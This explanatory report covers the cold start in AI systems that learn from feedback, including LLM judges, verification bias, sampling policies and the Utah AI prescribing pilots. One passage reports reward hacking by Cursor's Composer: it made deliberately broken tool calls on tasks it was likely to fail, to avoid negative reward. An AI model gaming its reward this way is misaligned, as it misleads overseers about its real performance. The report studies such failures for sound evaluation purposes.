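# The cold-start problem in systems that learn from feedback: building the first human-judged reference set

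## What a system that learns from feedback lacks at the start

A system that learns from feedback is a deployed system whose later behaviour changes because of records of how its earlier outputs fared. Examples include a coding assistant whose developer retrains it on users' reactions and a customer-service assistant that consults its notes on past conversations. On its first day, such a system has no records to learn from, and the people running it have none to check it against. This period is its cold start. People usually get through it by the slow process of judging the first outputs themselves and keeping the verdicts as a standard for later checks, called a reference set.

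Language models can now grade other models' work quickly and cheaply. Whether human judging is still needed depends on how the feedback loop runs and what it lacks at the start.

### The feedback loop

Most deployed language models have no such loop. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives an everyday example: telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights, the numerical connection strengths that are set in training and determine how the model responds. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that a deployed model meets an enormous range of real tasks "yet gains nothing from these interactions". Developers have to build extra machinery for a model to learn from use.

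*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in formal steps. The survey covers coding agents, programs in which a language model edits and runs software, but the steps apply to any system that learns from feedback. Let A(t) be the system's configuration after t rounds of adaptation. The system receives an input and produces an output, along with a record τ of what it did. It then receives feedback f, and an update mechanism U proposes a new configuration, U(A(t), τ, f). If the proposal passes whatever test the operators have set, it becomes A(t+1). Otherwise, A(t+1) is the same as A(t).

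This scheme doesn't require the feedback f to be true. It can be a failed test, a complaint or another model's opinion, and U will process any of them. The acceptance step also needs evidence, which can't come from the output that prompted the update. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful repair may leave behind an overgeneralised lesson, and a failed one may contain a useful diagnosis. They also exclude systems that only keep logs, because they count a record as part of the loop only once later work uses it.

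Researchers divide the updatable parts of a system in different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists model, context, tools and architecture, whereas *ENGRAM* (2026) distinguishes only between changes to the weights and changes to the experience, skills or prompts outside them. For the cold start, it is enough to distinguish new weights, stored memory and revised instructions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses feedback to train its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then evaluates the new version to catch regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits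 that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Stored memory does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through an agent's past sessions, extracts recurring patterns and rewrites the notes the agent will consult next time. Developers can let the rewriting happen automatically or review the changes first. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of revising instructions called ACE, which treats the text a model reads before each task as a playbook and keeps editing it based on results.

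These forms differ in how easy mistakes are to undo. An operator who finds a false sentence in a playbook can delete it, but training spreads a false lesson across billions of weights, so it can't be deleted the same way, and it can affect far more decisions.

### One thousand replies

In an invented example, a company puts an assistant online to answer customers' questions. In its first round, before anyone has used any feedback, the assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, is 8%.

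The company also runs an automated judge, a second language model that reads each reply and flags the ones it classes as wrong. It flags 90 replies, of which 60 are wrong and 30 are fine.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Right replies | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, is 60/80, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of right outputs that it leaves unflagged, is 890/920, or 96.7%. A single accuracy figure would not show the difference between these rates. The judge is correct on 950 of the 1,000 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 920.

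The total number of flags can also mislead. The 90 flags give an estimated error rate of 9%, close to the true 8%, but only because the 20 misses and the 30 false alarms nearly cancel. If the assistant had made only 20 errors, a judge with the same rates of misses and false alarms would flag about 15 of them and about 32 of the 980 right replies. The company would then estimate an error rate of 4.7% when the true rate was 2%. Operators can correct the count only if they know both of the judge's rates.

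At launch the company knows neither. It can see only the bottom row of the table, 90 flagged and 910 not flagged. The table includes the other rows because the example is invented.

### Nothing to learn from, nothing to check against

The term "cold start" is used for two different shortages. A system may lack material to learn from, or its operators may lack reliable judgments of whether its behaviour is good. The first shortage often ends within days, since use produces transcripts whether or not anyone reads them, but the second can last indefinitely.

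Hajimiri and colleagues tested systems that had plenty to learn from but no reliable standard to check against. The systems were web agents, models that operate websites, and the tests used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated sites. One of the memory methods they added to the agents, from *ReasoningBank* (2025), stores a few short lessons after every task and labels them as coming from a success or a failure. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) explains that the label comes from the same model that attempted the task, which infers whether it succeeded from the request and its own record of actions. The model has no access to the benchmark's real evaluator.

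Over 187 shopping tasks, this produced more than 500 stored memories per run. When Hajimiri and colleagues compared the judge's marks with those of the benchmark's evaluator, 52.9% of the "successes" were failures with Gemini 3 Flash, and 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. The agent then retrieved those lessons in later tasks as advice on what works. The researchers argue that a more capable judge would not necessarily help, because the judge sees only the agent's account of its work and at most the final state of the browser. If the right answer depended on visiting certain pages, the judge never sees evidence that the agent visited them. A company running the same agent on live websites would have no benchmark evaluator to detect these errors.

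The reverse case, with perfect checking and nothing to learn from, exists mainly as an experiment. *Guess-and-Learn (G&L)* (Arnold, 2025) measures how many mistakes a model makes while it learns a task, starting with no labelled examples. The model picks an item from an unlabelled pool, must guess its label, and then receives the correct one. It updates itself after each guess or after a batch. Its score is the running total of wrong guesses. Ordinary benchmarks measure how good a model is at the end of training and don't count the mistakes it made while learning.

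On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large pretrained image model (ViT-B/16) at its best setting made 136 errors in its first 300 guesses. Random guessing would make about 270. Arnold compares this with a rough target of 7 to 12 errors for an ideal learner that has already sorted the images into ten clean piles and only needs to learn the piles' names. The probability that this learner guesses a name wrongly is 9/10 for the first pile, 8/9 for the second, and so on down to zero for the last. These add up to about 7.07 expected errors, and a few ambiguous digits account for the rest. The target assumes the sorting is already done, which is much of the work, so the size of the gap deserves some scepticism.

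The comparison between real models doesn't depend on the target. On the digits, small, simple models made fewer early errors than large pretrained ones. The best small models made roughly 80 to 100 errors, though Arnold's results are inconsistent about which one did best. On news articles, pretraining helped, and the language model BERT made the fewest errors, about 80 to 130 in 300. So prior knowledge can shorten this kind of cold start on some tasks, but it doesn't eliminate it. The experiment also assumes a source that supplies the correct answer after every guess, which a new deployment lacks.

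### Recommenders and active learning

The phrase is older than either of these uses. In research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, it refers to new items and new users. Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, studied items that no one had yet rated. A recommender that only compares people's ratings cannot recommend such items, so they used the items' attributes instead. They withheld all ratings for 331 of 1,682 films and predicted who would watch them from the actors in the cast. They noted that others used the phrase for a start-up with no purchase history, which is closer to the subject of this report. Researchers still use the phrase in the recommender sense. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, define the problem as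 modelling new users or items, or ones with few interactions.

A recommender lacks information about taste, which carries over reasonably well between similar things. Correctness carries over less easily, because a wrong reply can be almost identical to the right one. For example, a reply that gives customers 30 days to return a purchase may differ from the right reply only in the number.

Active learning aims to reduce human labelling by having the model choose which examples people label, typically the ones it is least sure about. According to *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026), the model has trouble choosing at the start because its estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable while labels are scarce. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, cite benchmarks in which picking examples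 at random beats well-known selection strategies when there are no labels yet and the budget is small. *Cold-Start Active Correlation Clustering* (2025) shows that a little information supplied in advance can change this. Selection by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, worked very well when the researchers supplied 1% of the information beforehand, but degraded badly at 0.1% or zero.

A model that can already do the task to some extent can need far less human labelling. In *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation*, Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio (2026) simulated an annotator correcting the passages a model was least sure of. After 200 corrections, the model, which had first been trained on synthetic examples, matched one trained on the full set of 1,490. If the company with the assistant can have only 100 replies reviewed and picks those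 the assistant is least certain about, it is relying on the assistant's uncertainty estimates before anyone has tested them.

### Verdicts and answers

A reference set can hold two kinds of record, which people often treat as interchangeable. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The policy is 14 days, the assistant replies "30 days", and a reviewer marks the reply wrong. The stored question, reply and verdict make up a judged output. After an update, the assistant answers the same question with "21 days". The stored verdict can't directly show whether this reply is correct, because the reviewer only ruled out "30 days".

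If the reviewer had also written down "14 days", the company would have a reference answer, which is a correct answer that can be used to score any system's reply to that question. Guess-and-Learn uses reference answers, since the learner receives the correct label whatever it guessed. When only two answers are possible, a verdict gives the same information as a reference answer, because marking one answer "wrong" identifies the other as correct. The difference matters much more with free text, where even a verdict of "right" is of limited use because another correct reply may share hardly any words with the approved one.

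Microsoft's *Efficient Ground Truth Generation for Search Evaluation* (2025) describes an engineering team that faced this limitation while building a search system for a manufacturer's technical documents. The team had plenty of documents but almost no record of which ones answered which queries, and it called this a cold-start problem. Checking all 1,839 documents against 23 queries would have taken 42,297 judgments. The team instead pooled the top 100 results from several search methods and had GPT-4o, a language model, score them for relevance, which left 246 query-document pairs for experts to judge.

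Each expert verdict applies to one query and one document. If a later search method finds a document that the experts did not judge for that query, the team has to assume it is irrelevant. That assumption will sometimes be false. On a subset that experts had judged independently, the chosen cut-off missed about 10% of the relevant documents.

Both kinds of record are estimates of the ground truth, meaning what is actually correct. A reviewer can misread the policy, and the policy can change.

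### The regress argument

The objection to letting the automated judge fill in the missing verdicts is that it leads to a regress. The argument is easiest to assess one premise at a time.

1. To trust the assistant's replies on evidence, the company needs at least a rough idea of their error rate.
2. An error rate is a count of wrong outputs, so it requires verdicts on outputs.
3. If an automated judge gives the verdicts, the count is only as good as the judge, so the company needs the judge's own error rates.
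4. Those rates require verdicts on the judge's verdicts. If a second judge gives them, premise 3 applies to the second judge.

The chain of judges therefore goes on forever, stops at a judge that the company trusts without evidence, or ends in something that no machine in the chain produced. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls the first outcome an infinite monitoring chain and considers it inevitable whenever the ground truth is unknown and we don't want to trust the experts. In practice, researchers who report a judge's accuracy have taken the third option. *ReasoningBank* could report an accuracy of 72.7% for its judge because the benchmark came with correct labels. *JudgeBench* (2024) also tests judges on problems with labelled answers.

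*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) observes that judging a judge is simpler than doing the original task, so judging may get easier further along the chain. That's plausible, and a short chain may be enough in practice. But simplicity alone doesn't establish that the third judge has a low error rate.

Comparing judges with each other does better. Suppose two judges give opposite verdicts on 40 of the 1,000 replies. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 40 mistakes between them, and at least one judge has made 20 or more. The company learns this without knowing any of the correct answers. Agreement, however, sets no upper limit on the number of errors. If the second judge flags exactly the same 90 replies as the first, the two agree perfectly and each is still wrong 50 times. Corrada-Emmanuel states explicitly that logical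 consistency cannot show that agreeing judges are correct.

Anthropic offers a separate grader that scores an agent's work against a written rubric without seeing the agent's reasoning. This removes one way for the grader and the agent to make the same mistake, but the grader's sensitivity and specificity are still unknown.

People also make mistakes, so the objection to a judge with an unmeasured error rate applies to human reviewers too. In the human judgments behind MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, agreement was only about 80%, according to the figure Corrada-Emmanuel cites. A fallible reviewer can still end the chain by bringing in a fact that neither model generated, as the third route requires, for example by opening the returns policy and reading "14 days". Merely reading the reply and finding it plausible adds very little. The argument therefore supports human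 review only where reviewers have access to something that settles the question, and their error rate still needs measuring.

### Where a test can do the job

The conclusion requires something from outside the chain, but that needn't be a person. A compiler can check whether code compiles. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives examples from computer use, such as whether the agent ordered the right item or submitted the tax return. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents which already receive a reward signal should keep learning from it, and that making them wait for human intervention wastes performance indefinitely. For tasks like these, the premise that verdicts must come from a judge is false, and the shortage of things to check against may end after the first test run.

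The exception is narrower than it looks, because a test checks only what its author thought to check. Zhou and colleagues note that passing tests cover selected behaviour and do not necessarily show that a repair is secure or well made. If a model wrote the tests, the regress starts again, because the tests themselves need checking. The system can also credit the wrong component for a successful run. Hajimiri and colleagues examined a method that writes small reusable functions for a web agent and tries each one out before storing it. On shopping tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the new function failed at its first use in 72.2% of trials. In more than half of those trials, the agent recovered by other means, so the method counted the trial as a success and stored the possibly broken function.

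A model trained on outcomes that stand in for quality also learns to exploit the difference between the two. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark and that each such trick works as a bug report. They may be right, but it was Cursor's staff who noticed the drop in editing and rewrote the reward.

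Most conversation offers no such test. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* observes that real use rarely yields a numerical reward and mostly returns text. A program could check some of the assistant's 1,000 replies, for instance by comparing a statement about an order's status with the database. But the customer who read "30 days" may discover the error three weeks later, when the shop refuses the shoes, or may keep the shoes and never find out. To check a reply like that, someone has to look up the policy.

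## Why the first outputs are reviewed in full

Looking up the policy for each reply takes a person a couple of minutes, so the company has to decide how many of the assistant's first 1,000 replies to check, and which ones. It could choose full review, in which people judge every reply, flagged or not. It could instead have them check a random 100, or only the 90 that the automated judge flagged. Checking only the flagged replies looks efficient because two-thirds of them are wrong.

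### The same 1,000 replies under three policies

The table shows what the company would learn under each policy, assuming for now that reviewers make no mistakes. The figures for the random sample are averages because the result depends on which replies are in it.

| | Replies read | Errors found | Reported error rate | Judge's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 75% |
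| Random sample | 100 | 8 | 8%, give or take 5 points | 75%, based on 8 errors |
| Flagged replies only | 90 | 60 | 6% | 100% |

Reading only the flagged replies is the quickest way to find errors. Reviewers find one error for every 1.5 replies they read this way, compared with one for every 12.5 when they read everything or choose at random. A company should use this method if its only goal is to fix as many replies as possible in an afternoon.

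The company makes a mistake when it uses the verdicts as a measurement. It divides 60 errors by 1,000 replies and reports an error rate of 6%. The true rate is 8%, because the judge missed another 20 errors among the 910 replies nobody read, and the company counts unread replies as correct. The judge also appears to catch every error, because the reviewers read only the replies it flagged, but it caught only 60 of the 80 errors. If the company then decides that unflagged replies need no human review, it will never collect the evidence that could prove that decision wrong.

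### Verification bias

Medical researchers know this mistake as verification bias. They evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a more reliable procedure, but that procedure is often costly or unpleasant, so doctors mostly order it for patients who have already tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers have little information about how many men below it have cancer. Begg and Greenes published the standard analysis of verification bias in 1983.

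Verification bias is a common error. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies, and another that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. For coronary artery disease, 31 of 33 studies had it.

Reading only the flagged replies still gives some figures correctly. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. The share of the company's flagged replies that are wrong is a predictive value, so 60 out of 90 is correct. Sensitivity is the share of all wrong replies that were flagged, so it can't be calculated without knowing how many of the unread replies are wrong.

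Begg and Greenes also provided a correction, which requires checking at least some of the cases that tested negative. Suppose the company reads all 90 flagged replies and a random 91 of the 910 unflagged ones, and finds 2 errors among the 91. It assumes that the unflagged replies it didn't read contain errors at the same rate, which makes 20 in total:

corrected sensitivity = (90 × 60/90) ÷ (90 × 60/90 + 910 × 2/91) = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

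The correction can reverse a conclusion about a test. In Cronin and Vickers' hypothetical example, doctors screen 500 patients with a scan. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients who had biopsies gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%, so the scan misses many cancers but correctly clears most patients who don't have cancer.

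This method would let the company estimate the true sensitivity by reading 181 replies instead of all of them, but the estimate depends heavily on the very small number of errors found among the 91 unflagged replies. If there is one error, the corrected sensitivity is 86%. If there are four, it is 60%. There is also about a 12% chance that there are none, in which case the formula gives 100% and the company is no better off than before.

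Cronin and Vickers found the same instability when they simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had their results verified. They set the test's true accuracy at 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five repetitions on the same simulated patients gave corrected values from 0.55 to 0.85. They also re-examined a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. That study had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. A large heart study that had found 32 missed cases gave a stable result. The correction works when reviewers have found plenty of the test's misses, but the company's judge missed only 20, and finding all of them means reading all 910 unflagged replies.

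Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal, launched in January 2026, shows what full review adds. Doctronic's AI system either recommends renewing an existing prescription or escalates the case to a physician, and in the pilot's first phase physicians review the recommended renewals too. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and in 9% of those the reviewing physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI had escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate.

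Out of every 100 requests, the AI correctly escalated about 19 and failed to escalate about 6 or 7 that a physician would not have approved as they stood. If those 6 or 7 all count as misses, the AI's sensitivity to cases needing a physician was about 75%. If physicians had reviewed only the escalated cases, they would have seen none of the misses.

### Outcomes that never happen

Reading every reply removes verification bias because the correct return period exists whether or not anyone looks it up. Other outcomes exist only if someone makes a particular decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans and wanted to automate its decisions. Its records showed whether approved borrowers had repaid, so the company could check who was right when the AI would have refused someone a loan officer had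 approved. It could not check cases where the AI would have approved someone the officer had refused, because there was no loan to repay.

Lakkaraju and co-authors named this the selective labels problem in 2017. As with verification bias, the missing cases aren't a random subset, but more checking doesn't fix the problem. A hospital can offer a biopsy to a patient who tested negative, whereas no expert can find out whether a person would have repaid a loan they never received.

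Researchers can still put limits on the answer. Suppose loan officers refused 50 applicants whom the AI would have approved. Anywhere from none to all 50 might have defaulted, so the AI's total number of bad loans is uncertain by 50. D'Amour describes work by Ben-Michael and co-authors that narrows such a range using a randomised trial, in which some officers decide with AI assistance and others without it. Each group approves some applicants of a kind the other refuses, so the trial provides more outcomes than either group would alone. Some uncertainty remains because both groups would refuse some applicants whom the AI would have approved.

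The problem would affect the assistant if the company withheld every flagged reply. Reviewers could still decide whether a withheld reply stated the policy correctly, but they could not learn whether the customer would have understood it. Likewise, physicians in the Utah pilot can judge whether a renewal was appropriate, but when they stop one, nobody observes what would have happened to the patient had it gone through. Reviewing every output therefore leaves some questions about consequences unanswered.

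### Failures nobody has thought of

At launch, a company doesn't have a list of known failures from which to design small, targeted checks. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 200 chance of giving the wrong refund rule to someone who paid with a gift card, and the judge doesn't flag the error because it makes the same mistake. The probability that 100 random replies contain no instance of this failure is 0.995^100, or about 61%. For 1,000 replies, it is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%.

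One instance may not be enough, because a reviewer could easily mistake a single wrong refund for a random slip. Two or more suggest a pattern, and the policies differ more in their chance of catching two than of catching one. A sample of 100 replies has about a 9% chance of containing at least two instances, compared with 96% for 1,000 replies.

The same reasoning tells the company what it may conclude from finding nothing. Let p be the true rate of some failure. The probability that n replies in a row are free of it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

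(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n outputs contain no errors of a given kind, the rate of such errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 1 in 20.

The assistant made 80 errors, so the company can't apply the rule to all errors together, but it can apply it to one kind of failure. If reviewers read all 1,000 replies and none reveals another customer's details, the rate of such leaks is probably below 0.3%. If they read a sample of 100 and found no leaks, the company could claim only that the rate is probably below 3%. If they read only the 90 flagged replies, it could claim almost nothing about the rate, because the unread replies might contain leaks.

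Even a limit of 0.3% may be too high. A company that sends 100,000 replies a month could have 300 leaks a month and still be within that limit. Reviewers would need to find no leaks in about 30,000 replies to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Full review of a first round is good at exposing failures that happen every few hundred outputs, but it is weak evidence about very rare disasters. The company needs some other protection against those, such as denying the assistant access to other customers' records.

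### Errors that the system reuses

An unnoticed error misleads one customer, and in a system that learns from feedback, it can also become material for later replies. Suppose the assistant stores the "30 days" reply as a good example, retrieves it in 50 later conversations about returns, and repeats the mistake in a fifth of them. The missed error then leads to ten more, for a total of 11 wrong replies. In general the total is 1 + rq, where r is the number of times the system reuses the error and q is the share of those uses that produce another wrong reply. The system has the most time to reuse errors from the first round.

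This is a good argument for keeping unreviewed outputs out of the learning process, but a weaker one for reviewing every output. The company could read a random 100 replies, let the assistant learn only from those, and never store the other 900, so no unnoticed error would enter its memory. Full review gives the assistant ten times as much checked material, which may or may not be worth the reviewers' time. The argument applies fully only when the system learns from everything it does, or when the operators can't easily separate reviewed outputs from unreviewed ones.

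### What a random sample does nearly as well

Full review is an inefficient way to measure the average error rate. If the company uses the assistant's 1,000 replies to estimate how it will perform in future, a random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and reading all 1,000 reduces that to about 1.7. A sample of 100 is enough if the company only wants to know whether the error rate is nearer to 8% or 30%.

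Factory inspectors reached a similar view long ago. Girshick (1954), in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, described a plan he had developed for checking punched cards at the US Census Bureau. Clerks inspected one card in every 20 or 50, and checked a whole batch only if defects accumulated too quickly. Girshick distinguished partial inspection, which supplies information for decisions, from full inspection, which removes defects from the product. He called any inspection of work that was already good enough "in a sense wasteful", but wrote that a plan should supply information about the process if none exists at the start.

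The company therefore needs reasons other than estimating the average to read the remaining 900 outputs. One is to find rare failures. Another is to build a larger collection of verdicts for later use. Full review gives the company 80 known errors, including the 20 that the judge missed, whereas a random sample gives it about 8, including about 2 that the judge missed. The larger set is much more useful for testing whether a new judge catches errors that the old one missed.

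The harm that review prevents also depends on when people read the replies. If they read them before customers do, full review stops 80 wrong replies, flag-only review stops 60, and a random sample stops about 8. If they read them a week later, they can only send corrections. To stop the last 20 errors, the company has to read another 910 replies after the 90 flagged ones, or about 45 for each error, which is hard to justify for a dispute about shoes.

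Reviewing every early output is much easier to justify for medicines. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the roughly 190 drugs on Doctronic's list include blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill.

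Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch. The company's only publication at that point compared the system's diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 online consultations, which is a different task. Bressman's objection is serious because full review protects patients only as well as the reviewing physicians do. But before launch, physicians can produce data on how the system handles refill requests only by running it on past or simulated ones.

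Physician review in Utah seems to have prevented only modest harm so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, using a published framework for medical risk, and its ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, since physicians had to authorise every request.

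### Tired reviewers

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Girshick warned in a footnote to his plan that inspecting everything does not always yield perfect material, because the size of the task usually makes people careless. He cited experience for this and did not quantify it, so the figures that follow are only illustrations.

If reviewers miss one error in ten, whether or not the judge flagged the reply, full review finds 72 of the 80 errors and the company reports an error rate of 7.2%, which is a tolerable mistake. The problem is worse if reviewers can see the judge's flags and read unflagged replies less carefully. Suppose they catch all 60 flagged errors but only 10 of the 20 unflagged ones. The company then reports an error rate of 7%, and the judge's sensitivity appears to be 60 out of 70, or 86%, when it is really 60 out of 80, or 75%. Verification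 bias has returned even though the reviewers read every reply. Hiding the flags until reviewers have given their verdicts removes this cause of the bias.

When reviewers tire, a small sample read carefully can give a better estimate of the average error rate than a large one. If the true rate is 8%, reviewers who overlook half of all errors in 1,000 replies will report 4%, while a careful reading of 100 would usually get closer to 8%. The larger sample is still better for catching rare failures. Even reviewers who overlook half the errors have about an 8% chance of missing every instance of the gift-card failure in 1,000 replies, compared with 61% for a flawless reading of 100. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n for a clean record of n outputs. A company can get some of both benefits by having a second person carefully reread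 a random portion of the replies, which also gives an estimate of how much the first reader overlooked.

Checking every item in a dataset does not establish its accuracy, though researchers sometimes report it as if it did. For *ECHOES*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,061 items that test how well AI models understand what is on a screen, for instance which tab is active or what changed between two screenshots. People reviewed every item for errors and ambiguity, but the researchers are careful to call this "100% review coverage, not an independently measured annotation-accuracy rate". To measure accuracy, they would have needed a separate set of trusted answers or a second group of reviewers working independently.

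Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, filtered the candidate items before people saw them, so the full review covered only the items that remained. If the models wrongly discarded items they found confusing, the benchmark may be easier than it should be, and the reviewers could not have detected this.

Reviewers also disagree with one another when they aren't tired. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves. Agreement with one reviewer can't separate the AI's errors from the reviewer's, so this result alone doesn't show that the AI is as good as a clinician.

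### When there is too much to read

At two minutes each, 1,000 replies take one person about 33 hours to review, which is most of a working week. An assistant that sends 100,000 replies a day would need more than 400 people reading full-time. If reviewers cannot get through each day's outputs that day, the backlog keeps growing. Companies can reduce the load by opening a new system to a small group of users first and by limiting full review to an initial block of outputs.

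Utah has done this in its pilots. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and then they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often physicians agreed with the AI's acceptances and, separately, with its denials, so a high score on one can't hide a low score on the other. The agreement also calls for a language model to judge every patient interaction and for clinical outcomes to be used in training the AI. The physicians' verdicts from the first two phases could therefore show how well the automated judge performs before anyone depends on it.

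A similar arrangement covers an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they have gone out, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. The first reviews can prevent harm because they happen before the prescriptions go out, while the later ones mostly add evidence.

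If each patient counts as one output, the rule of three implies that a failure not seen in 250 patients probably has a rate below 1.2%, and one not seen in 1,250 has a rate below about 0.24%. For the acne app, the limits are 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The app's smaller round is easier to defend for a cream whose most likely side effect is dry skin than it would be for a blood thinner.

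Reviewers can check many cases in total and still see very few of any one kind. If a group of drugs makes up 2% of requests, 250 refills will include about five from that group. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact calculation shows that five refills without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Utah later changed this part of the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now leaves the first phase only after 250 refills within that group, and the office must still approve the move.

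The assistant's company could do the same by setting a minimum number of fully reviewed replies for returns, deliveries and payments. It should also review every reply in the chosen block, including dull and apparently easy ones, because skipping those would bring back the problem with reading only flagged replies. Even then, a first round in October won't include the questions customers ask about Christmas returns in January.

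## How human reviews become a reference set

After a full review of the first round, the company has 1,000 replies and a reviewer's judgment of each. It can't yet use those judgments as a standard, because two reviewers may have followed different rules, or one may have grown stricter during the week. Months later, nobody may remember why a particular reply was marked wrong.

To build a reference set, a company chooses judges, drafts criteria, and has the judges apply them separately to a small batch of replies. It compares their verdicts, revises the criteria, and has the judges review the same replies again. Someone then settles the remaining disagreements and records the results. Most of the difficulty is in the criteria, because people don't fully know their own criteria until they have used them.

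### Choosing the judges

The simplest arrangement is to rely on one expert. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide drawn from work with more than 30 companies, recommends finding the person whose judgment matters most to the product, such as the customer service director for a support chatbot. One person is likely to be more consistent than a committee, but without anyone else's verdicts to compare, the company can't tell whether the expert is applying a rule that others could follow or a personal habit.

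A two-tier arrangement solves this problem but costs more. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well AI models answer questions about the news. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards and decided hard cases, while subject specialists applied the standards to individual answers. Similarly, the company's head of customer service could write the rules and settle disputes, while two experienced agents read the replies.

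Senior researchers aren't always the most careful reviewers. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited current PhD students to check claims in long research reports written by AI, because more senior researchers in a pilot had often been less alert to fine detail.

Reviewers' availability can matter as much as their skill. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited fifteen clinicians over two years to annotate notes, and ten quit. Annotators took eight weeks on average, and a pilot batch of 300 notes became the final dataset. The company's replies are much shorter than these notes, but it should still plan the size of its set around the reviewers it has.

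### Drafting criteria and trying them out

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) begin by showing senior experts the same AI-written answers and asking them to explain their verdicts in detail. A small group then turns the explanations into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons.

The practitioner's guide recommends starting with pass or fail instead of a 1–5 scale, because reviewers interpret a 3 or a 4 differently. The expert also writes a critique of each output, detailed enough for a new employee to follow. The critique can explain why an output passed despite its faults.

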